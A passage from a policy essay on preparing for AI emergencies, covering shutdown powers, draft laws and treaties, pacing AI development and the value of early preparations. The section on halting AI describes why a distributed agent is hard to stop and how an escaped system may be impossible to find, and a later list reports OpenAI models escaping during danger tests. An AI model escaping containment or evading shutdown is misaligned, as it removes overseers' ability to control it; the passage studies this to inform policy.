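British politicians have proposed similar powers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Its proposals, summarised in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, include powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to models. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres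 if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk. The bill was still going through the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

The Civil Contingencies Act is broad enough to cover a dangerous data centre, so the claim that Britain has no such powers is slightly overstated. But nobody has used the Act, and ministers would have to satisfy its conditions and then work out what to order. A specific power would settle some of those questions beforehand.

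### Authority without staff or equipment

An order to shut down an AI system works only if someone can carry it out. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had done or nearly done harm. In about 80 per cent of them, nobody stopped the system. Perez judged that someone could have stopped it in 632 of those cases if the necessary law (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) had existed.

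AI agents and other highly autonomous systems showed the reverse pattern, with 30 technical gaps and only five legal ones. Most of these involved vehicles or robots, and how the study classified autonomy was among its least reliable parts. Perez also counted deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps, which raises the legal share for AI as a whole. The figures still suggest that new legal powers would help least with the systems that most worry people who want a kill switch.

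A software agent can be hard to stop because its parts run in different places. One company may run the model while another runs the program that uses it, on a third company's servers. If the model's developer cuts off access, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect, and shutting down one server does not prevent a copy of the program from starting on another. Perez found that no law in force lets officials order a halt at the level of the servers, chips or power supply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly simple while an AI system stays inside known data centres, but warns that finding one that has escaped could be "effectively impossible".

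In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can already require the emergency shutdown of a system to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that this power would work, because no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. The American bill would give the job to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. A British minister would face another limit, since a model used in Britain may run on servers abroad.

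Governments can discover many of these problems in a drill. Officials could pick a model, issue a mock order late on a Friday and time how long the company takes to confirm that every copy has stopped. They would learn whom to call, which hospitals or power companies depend on the model, and whether anyone can check the company's answer.

### From a flu bill to the Coronavirus Act

A draft bill needs no staff or equipment until legislators pass it, so it is cheaper to keep than a standby authority and harder to abuse. Mason describes how Britain entered the Second World War with emergency legislation and a plan for reorganising the government already prepared. Parliament passed the main emergency powers in a single day, on 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war.

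The best modern example of a law drafted in advance began with Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic in October 2016. Officials concluded that Britain would need new laws in a real pandemic, and they drafted a pandemic influenza bill over the next few years. When COVID-19 arrived, they adapted it into the Coronavirus Bill, which Health Secretary Matt Hancock introduced on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons passed the bill on 23 March, and the Lords passed it on 25 March. It became law that day.

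Parliament was therefore able to pass an Act of more than 300 pages in six days. It covered subjects such as bringing retired nurses back to work, holding court hearings by video and registering deaths. Experts in several departments had already worked through many of the details, which they could hardly have done well in a few weeks. But ministers did not introduce the bill until seven weeks after the WHO had declared an international emergency. The draft saved writing time but did not affect how long ministers took to decide that they needed it.

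The draft was also written for the wrong disease, pandemic flu. British planners had assumed that flu would spread whatever the government did, so the draft concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dead people. On 26 March, the government used a different law, the Public Health Act of 1984, to make the rules that kept people in England at home. One day after introducing the bill, ministers announced a scheme to pay the wages of people who could not work, and they had to add a clause for it.

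Speed also led to mistakes. The Act gave the police powers over people who might be infectious, but officers used them against people who had only broken lockdown rules. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong. However, most of the Act's temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and ministers agreed during the debate to let the Commons vote every six months on whether to keep them.

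Some groups have also drafted AI bills in advance. The campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and create powers to monitor and restrict AI work that might lead to it. Legislators could start from its wording in a crisis. However, the flu bill saved time partly because the departments that would carry it out had helped to write it, and an outside draft has not had that input.

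### Treaty texts written before governments agree

A treaty text can also be drafted before it has the political support to be adopted. Chatham House gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They had replaced substances that destroy the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own version the same year. Governments adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

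Chatham House argues that the existing draft made a quick agreement possible once governments were ready. That is a fair description of the last stage, since governments agreed only in November 2015 to work seriously towards an amendment and finished 11 months later. But the draft was already six years old when they agreed to do that work. Delegates in Kigali still had to bargain over the dates, and they gave India, Pakistan and several Gulf states until 2028 to stop increasing their use of HFCs, four years longer than most developing countries. The amendment then took another 26 months to enter into force.

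A full draft for AI already exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries over time. Its main limits concern the number of computing operations used to train a model:

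- Above 10^24 operations, training is prohibited.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10^22, there are no restrictions on the amount of training.

The agreement would also ban some research into better training methods. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility.

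Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once, so they include a staged plan for moving from the present situation to the full agreement. As in Choussat and Khoja's plan, inspectors would come first and tamper-resistant equipment later. Governments could start with what they can already do, but they would need enough political support at each stage to reach the next.

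Numbers in a draft like this go out of date quickly. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every eight months, a model trained within the 10^24 limit could already match one that needed three times as much computing in November 2025, 13 months ago. After three years, it could match one that had needed nearly 23 times as much. Scher and colleagues expect this problem and would let the members change the limits during negotiations or afterwards. Chatham House similarly recommends fixing a treaty's basic structure early and writing the rest in modules that negotiators can choose from or amend.

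Chatham House also thinks governments should agree on the main obligations when they write the first draft. National governments wrote the HFC proposals and knew what they were willing to accept. The superintelligence agreement came from independent researchers, who acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their text could save negotiators months of work on definitions and inspections, but the United States and China would still have to decide whether to stop.

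## Slowing AI development to gain time

Emergency laws and draft treaties mostly shorten the time needed to respond. Companies and governments can also lengthen the warning time by slowing AI development, which people in the field now usually call pacing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. Development can continue under pacing, but more slowly.

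### Who gains time from each method

| Method | Interval it lengthens | Who gains time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Misuse clock | Defenders who get the model first | Ends when someone else releases a comparable model |
| One company's pause | Forecast clock, slightly | Mainly the company's own safety and security staff | Rivals continue |
| Coordinated limit | Forecast clock | Everyone preparing for the capability | Companies and countries outside the limit |
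| Export controls on chips | Open-weight lag and rivals' forecast clock | The country in the lead | The leading companies do not slow down |

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by giving it to the defenders in Project Glasswing and withholding it from the public. But staff were already using the model inside the company, where it could cause an accident or speed up research on its successor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes delaying internal use too. A developer would register a fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing during a set period. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

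A pause by one company gives the world only as much extra time as its rivals need to catch up. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead and stops for six. After two months a rival reaches the same level and carries on, so each later capability arrives about two months late. When the pause ends, the company that paused is four months behind. Anthropic has made this objection, saying in a statement quoted in Downes's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is".

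### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They wanted "the option to buy time" but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

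IFP found the term "pacing" too vague to guide policy and suggested a more exact version. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that research. The company could instead use them to serve customers and develop new applications, or to make AI safer and society more resilient. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

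Thresholds could also make agreement easier. Someone who thinks that automated research will never get very fast gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if it does.

But a threshold can be set too late, because slowing down also has a response time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a related plan in which auditors halt a company's work if it cannot show that a new model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work less well than expected.

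In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose starting to slow AI development immediately, first by capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses for this research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

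### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

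Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures for the training delay and the waiting periods are medians from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the figure for the cap is from Larsen and Dean.

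| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

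The six-week delay in training sets progress back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with their existing models, so when training starts in January they will have six more weeks of improvements to use in it. They lose only the help the new model would have given them during those six weeks.

Suppose the new model would make research 6 per cent faster. Having it six weeks late sets research back by 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. If the model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set research back three weeks, because researchers would miss six weeks' worth of progress at the old speed and then make it up twice as fast. The same delay therefore gains more time as AI does more of the research.

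A 14-day wait gains more time than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each wait slows work on the next model, which arrives later and then has its own 14-day wait. The slowdown is slight because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only a little worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They note that Amodei had hoped pacing would gain "an extra year or two".

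All of these estimates come from one group's model of a process that has not happened yet. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The waiting-period estimates assume that companies apply the waiting periods to every small improvement, which is stricter than Anthropic's promise. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers because it follows from whether research continues.

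Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of a few days, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of its commercial lead while the world gains less than a week. The delay also gives the company's security team six more weeks, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that does not exist yet.

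Some people doubt that the delay is much of a sacrifice. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Readers cannot tell from the announcement alone, though Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and far more powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would gain only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one.

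### Benefits lost and rivals who continue

Slowing AI also delays any benefits it would bring. IFP mentions economic growth and new cures for diseases, and Amodei gives similar reasons for rejecting a general pause. Reallocation reduces this loss because more people can use existing models while they wait for better ones, but treatments that depend on models not yet trained would still be delayed.

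The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a longer American slowdown could let China take the lead. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. The American lead would then shrink by less, but it could still disappear.

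Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, extra computing power increasingly works like extra staff, so the United States could slow down and still speed up later if it had to. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, such as China pooling its chips in one project while American companies compete with one another, or export controls no longer working.

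Some supporters of a slowdown also want stricter export controls, to extend the American lead over China. Amodei backs three export-control bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Controls that kept China a year behind instead of six months would let American companies slow down by up to six months more before losing the lead. But they might also make China less willing to sign an agreement, and a longer slowdown would probably need one.

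Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any lead over competitors would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would ban superintelligence altogether.

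### Progress stored up for later

A pause can also make the next advance more sudden. Suppose companies train no new models for 16 months, while researchers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every 8 months. The first model trained after the pause gets a fourfold gain from better methods all at once, plus any gain from chips the company bought during the pause. Without the pause, evaluators might have tested one or two intermediate models and anticipated the advance.

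The proposal for staged internal release therefore lets companies continue training and delays only the use of the results. A cap on computing power for research slows the development of new methods. In the economic formula described earlier, cutting computing power to a quarter halves the speed of research. The slowdown could be larger because AI systems that do research also run on this computing power. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that a cap works sooner, that a waiting period has more effect later, and that ideally both would be used.

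### Time that nobody uses

In the earlier example about pathogens, the rule on DNA screening came four months too late. Suppose companies agree to a slowdown that postpones the danger by six months. If officials keep working, they finish two months early. But if the danger seems less urgent and they put the work aside for six months, they are four months late again. If the slowdown gains only three months, they are a month late even if they keep working.

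An economic model suggests that how a company uses the time can matter more than the delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving some of it from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

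These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody can measure yet, and the model limits how long a capability may be delayed. They also conflict with part of IFP's plan, which counts giving customers more computing power as a good use of what pacing frees up. In Gan's main case, customers give up computing power.

### When a limit should end

Companies and countries may refuse to accept a limit on AI development unless they know what would end it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed ending each limit when safety research reaches a milestone. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete standard.

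Loss is easy to express as a number, but it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Companies could therefore obey the limit and still build more capable models. They might also cheat by making a model's loss misleadingly high. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a very capable model could never use the letter Z, and would then predict ordinary text worse than its abilities warranted.

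Finke compares several ways to end an international cap on the computing power used for training:

- A fixed date is easy to check, but it can arrive while AI is still dangerous.
- A period without serious AI incidents is also easy to check, but weaker models behaving well is poor evidence about stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could even cause an incident.
- A judgement by experts that the world is prepared follows the real danger most closely, but governments may dispute it or resent giving experts so much power.

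Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when a treaty should end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and none specified what had to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly say how a country can leave.

The fixed-term cap that Finke recommends would last five years. The conditions for raising it would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the member countries could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

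A country could also withdraw at four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to compete. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. Five years might be enough to develop most of the verification equipment that a lasting agreement would need. But a single withdrawal could end the slowdown much sooner, so to be safe, engineers would need to finish some useful parts before the fifth year.

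## Choosing which preparations to make now

Engineers can develop verification equipment before governments decide whether to limit AI. This is an option-preserving action, a step taken now to keep a later response possible or make it quicker. Building a working prototype does not commit anyone to an agreement. The full response would be to install monitors in every large data centre and cap training runs, and a government that did this early would bear most of the burden even if the danger never appeared.

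Dutch water planners make the same distinction. Haasnoot and colleagues describe adaptive plans as a mix of low-regret short-term actions and larger measures for later. The Delta Programme planned to supply fresh water to the west of the country by enlarging a channel near Gouda to carry 15 cubic metres a second. It postponed a further enlargement, to 24 cubic metres a second, until the need became clearer.

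Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply this idea to AI. They want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now and use company reports, whistleblower protection, model testing and expert staff to build the ability to regulate well later. Recruiting experts and designing flexible legal powers take years, so they expect governments will start too late if they wait until the risks are unmistakable. By contrast, signing the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would carry out the full response early by halting dangerous advances before a disaster.

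### Why waiting has value, and when it loses it

Economists study this choice as a problem of real options. A firm that can make an irreversible investment now or later holds something like a financial option, and investing uses it up. McDonald and Siegel showed that the usual rule, to invest if benefits exceed costs, leaves out the value of waiting. Under ordinary assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

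Waiting is worth less if the opportunity might disappear. Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, model a project whose value grows at a rate μ while the investor waits. The investor discounts the future at a rate r, and the opportunity vanishes at random at a rate λ. The investor should act when the project's value reaches

cost × β ÷ (β − 1), where β = (r + λ) ÷ μ

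Suppose the value grows by 10 per cent a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent. At an expiry rate of 15 per cent a year, β is 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 45 per cent, β is 5 and the investor should act once the project is worth 1.25 times its cost.

In another version of the model, the investor does not know the expiry rate. Each year the opportunity survives makes a low rate more likely, so the investor becomes more willing to wait. This reasoning assumes that the true rate never changes. Several years without an AI catastrophe would therefore give officials little reassurance if each year's AI systems were much more capable than the last.

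Long build times also weaken the case for waiting. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages investment when build times are short but can encourage it, up to a point, when they are long enough. A firm that waits for good news before starting a long project can't benefit from that news until the project is finished, while a firm that starts early can still drop the project if the news is bad.

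A small trial can be better than either waiting or committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares these three choices for companies adopting AI. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using AI. A pilot is valuable only because it changes what the company can do when it decides later. The paper also cites a warning that a series of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act, can lose only a limited amount, and will face a real choice later. By that test, a draft law that no legislature would ever consider does not preserve an option to act later.

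### What a preparation is worth

Suppose a preparation cuts the response time from R0 to R1. There are three possibilities:

- If the warning is shorter than R1, the response is late with or without the preparation.
- If the warning is at least R1 but shorter than R0, the response is in time only with the preparation.
- If the warning is R0 or longer, the response is in time anyway.

The preparation changes the outcome only in the middle case, so

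value = p × P(R1 ≤ W < R0) × L − C

Here p is the probability that the response will be necessary, W is the warning time, L is the loss that a timely response would prevent, and C is the cost of the preparation. The middle term is the probability that W falls in the useful range, given that the response is necessary.

In a hypothetical example, a response takes 36 months without preparation and 12 months with it. The response has a 20 per cent chance of being necessary and would avert a loss of $100 billion. The preparation costs $1 billion.

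| | Varied warnings | Mostly short warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 30% | 80% |
| 12 to 36 months | 50% | 15% |
| Over 36 months | 20% | 5% |
| Value of the preparation | $9 billion | $2 billion |

With varied warning times, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $10 billion. If most warnings last less than a year, it falls to $3 billion. It may then be best to prepare more. Suppose half of the short warnings last at least three months, and a second $1 billion would cut the response time from 12 months to three. The response would then be fast enough for another 40 per cent of warnings, which would add $7 billion after costs, more than the first $1 billion did.

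Longer warnings can help in the same way. IFP thinks that tighter controls on chips, better security and measures against copying could, in the best case, extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. If the lead is the warning time in this example, the government can respond in time only if it both prepares and extends the lead, because eight months is too short even for the prepared response and two years is too short for the unprepared one.

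The formula does not account for the good that a late response may still do, or for the fact that a preparation saves time only if it shortens the critical path. It also leaves out the risk that a preparation becomes useless before it is needed. If that risk is 20 per cent each year, the preparation has a 51 per cent chance of still working after three years. In the example with varied warnings, its value would fall from $9 billion to about $4 billion.

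*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) does a much fuller version of this calculation for vaccine factories. It considers a programme that could make enough vaccine for 70 per cent of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing. The programme would cost about $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year afterwards. Compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing, it would more than halve the time needed to vaccinate that many people, for an expected net gain of over $500 billion.

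The gain is large even though they put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at only about 1 per cent. Upkeep costs about twice as much as the initial investment, since $5 billion a year for ever is equivalent to $125 billion today at the 4 per cent discount rate they use.

Researchers can estimate the probabilities of epidemics from records since 1600. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so p and the distribution of warning times are largely guesses. The formula is still useful for comparing preparations, because some are worth their cost even under much less optimistic guesses than others require.

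### Six preparations, in order

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on keeping their options open, since even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the money. But experts and political attention are scarce, so the order of preparations matters. The table starts with those most likely to be useful across different threats and warning times. The order and the times in the last column are rough judgements.

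| Preparation | Step it shortens | Cost | Other uses | Goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff and company reports | Diagnosis | $84 million a year for CAISI | Advice on any AI policy | Within months if testing stops |
| Software repair and replaceable encryption | Implementation and taking effect | High, spread over many organisations | Protection from ordinary crime | In about a year |
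| Pathogen detection and vaccine capacity | Diagnosis and implementation | $80 million a year for detection; $60 billion, then $5 billion a year, for vaccines | Natural outbreaks | Over several years |
| Shared plans and drills | Agreement | Mainly staff time | Any large computer failure | In about a year |
| Verification prototypes | Implementation | Tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster | Checks between companies | In a few years, as chips change |
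| Draft laws and standby powers | Agreement and implementation | Little money but much political effort | Few | Within months for some numerical limits |

Expert staff come first because almost every response begins with someone working out what has happened. Their knowledge of particular models ages quickly, but testing each new model keeps it current. IFP's funding figure for CAISI, the American testing centre, would pay for 184 people. Bullock (2026) notes that AISI, the British counterpart, has ten times CAISI's funding. Reports from companies can cost even less than staff. According to Winter and Bullock, a rule that the American government proposed and then abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

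Software repair is next because attackers already exploit flaws, so p is close to 1. The warnings are also short, so mainly existing capacity will help. An organisation that lists where it uses encryption needs to update the list as it buys new systems, or it will have to start again in an emergency.

Pathogen detection and vaccine factories would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. IFP argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders in biology, because attackers mostly lack knowledge while defenders need factories and equipment. The detection system would test samples from travellers, sewage and hospitals for unfamiliar genetic material. It costs far less than the vaccine factories, so a government that could not afford both could start with detection.

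Shared plans and drills cost so little that they can start before the preparations higher on the list are finished. They can save days or weeks of argument, which matters most when the warning is short. However, a plan cannot make up for missing staff or equipment, and it goes out of date as people change jobs and companies change their systems.

Verification prototypes could save more time than anything else in the table, perhaps years. They rank lower because they are useful only if rival governments want an agreement and the equipment fits its terms. The hardware firm Amodo says that some tools can check several rules, while others can check only a single claim. Someone who expects a US-China agreement within a few years should rank prototypes near the top.

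Draft laws rank last mainly because they can become outdated quickly. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say that this threshold made sense when the legislature passed the bill in the summer of 2024 but was more or less obsolete by January 2025. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and later training, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but a cheaper model could clearly have fallen outside the law. Legislators can keep a law current for longer by letting an agency set the thresholds, though this gives unelected officials more power.

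*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses a different method to choose policies for Europe. Its evaluators rated more than 40 proposals and kept 20 that performed well in five possible futures, which range from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement. Its six most urgent actions include hiring AI experts at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure, which is consistent with the top of the table. CFG warns governments against picking single items, because missing parts would undermine the rest. That is true of a shutdown law, which needs people to carry it out, but expert staff and secure software are useful by themselves.

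### IFP's five criteria

IFP chose its 23 recommendations using criteria for policies that governments can adopt before they know how dangerous automated AI research will be. Each policy should:

1. Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely.
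4. Avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.
5. Avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The first criterion favours a large L, and the second and third keep down the net cost. The last two cover effects that are easy to leave out of a calculation. For example, if reporting a dangerous capability puts a company at a disadvantage, companies will have a reason not to look for such capabilities, and the government will get less warning.

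None of the five criteria concerns time, so a policy can meet them all and still be too slow to change the outcome. For example, IFP recommends reforms to help build power lines, which take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build in the United States. The reforms may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they will do little for a response that must work within two years. A sixth criterion, requiring a preparation to bring the response time below a plausible warning time, would fix this.

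### Objections to preparing early

Governments may prepare for the wrong threat, as Britain did when it drafted its pandemic bill for influenza. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, found that the government's only pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, was also designed for influenza. Officials virtually abandoned it when they first had to use it. Hallett also criticises the lack of a system for testing people and tracing their contacts that could expand in an emergency. Such a system would have been useful against many diseases. The failure is therefore a better reason to prepare for a range of threats than to forgo preparation.

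Early choices can also be hard to undo. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in which people can still change how a technology develops while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and control has become expensive and slow. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping as an example of acting too soon, because personal computers made it largely obsolete almost at once. To avoid the dilemma, they propose building the capacity to regulate now and leaving most of the rules for later.

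That only reduces the problem, because preparations create commitments too. Past decisions open some options and can close others (Haasnoot 2019). An agency that spends five years learning to measure training compute will have staff, equipment and contracts that give it reason to favour limits on compute, even if another measure would work better by then. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for two or three competing approaches and setting a date to drop the weaker ones.

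People can also abuse the tools. A device that monitors a data centre under a treaty might also help a government spy on a company's customers. Bullock acknowledges that a libertarian may worry that officials with more capacity to regulate will imagine problems to use it on, but replies that if rapid progress in AI causes a surge in public demand for regulation, companies might prefer a government that can regulate competently. That is a good argument for expertise, but it does not make abuse less likely.

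Amodo's more direct suggestion is equipment that would check a narrow set of claims without revealing model weights or customers' data. A government could later demand equipment that reveals more, so legal limits are necessary too. Another reason to create powers to collect information first is that they are less dangerous than powers to shut systems down.

The most worrying objection to preparation is that it makes people feel safer than they are. In 2019 many people, in Britain and abroad, believed Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Suppose officials think preparation has cut the response time from 36 months to 12, but the response would still take 30. If they start 12 months before the danger arrives, they will finish 18 months late. Without the preparation, they might have started 36 months ahead and finished in time. An untested preparation can therefore be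 worse than none. Officials can guard against this by timing realistic drills and using the measured time in their plans, even when it is embarrassingly long.

### When to act without waiting for a signal

Preparation cannot help with warnings shorter than R1. In the earlier example with varied warnings, these leave an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × $100 billion, or $6 billion. If most warnings are short, the expected loss is $16 billion. Carrying out the full response now would remove this loss, provided the work is finished before the danger arrives, so a government should be willing to pay up to that much more to act now than to prepare and wait.

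Acting before any signal makes most sense when even a prepared response would be too slow, the harm would be hard to reverse, and the cost would be tolerable if the danger never came. Several measures for AI already meet these conditions:

- Protecting model weights: IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal them and that companies cannot reliably prevent it. Nobody can take back a stolen copy. IFP cites an estimate by RAND of $37–50 million for a small secure data centre to prove the concept and $277–345 million for a large one.
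- Containing models during tests: in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped during the tests that were supposed to measure the danger. A secure data centre would help here too.
- Replacing encryption that protects long-lived secrets: spies can copy the messages now and read them later.
- Stockpiling respirators: if a dangerous pathogen is already spreading, new factories will take too long to supply them.

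Scher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. If people could lose control of AI permanently and without a usable warning, a government that waited for one would have no options left. But a halt would cost far more than any measure on the list, and rival powers would have to agree to it. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance in the near future. They accept that stronger regulation could become necessary if extremely powerful AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

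But those appearances are themselves signals that might come too late. CFG similarly argues that if AI automates its own improvement, governments would not have time to build the capacity to respond, so it must already be in place. If a prepared response takes 12 months and the likely warning time is six months, officials have to decide now whether to act, slow development down or accept the risk.
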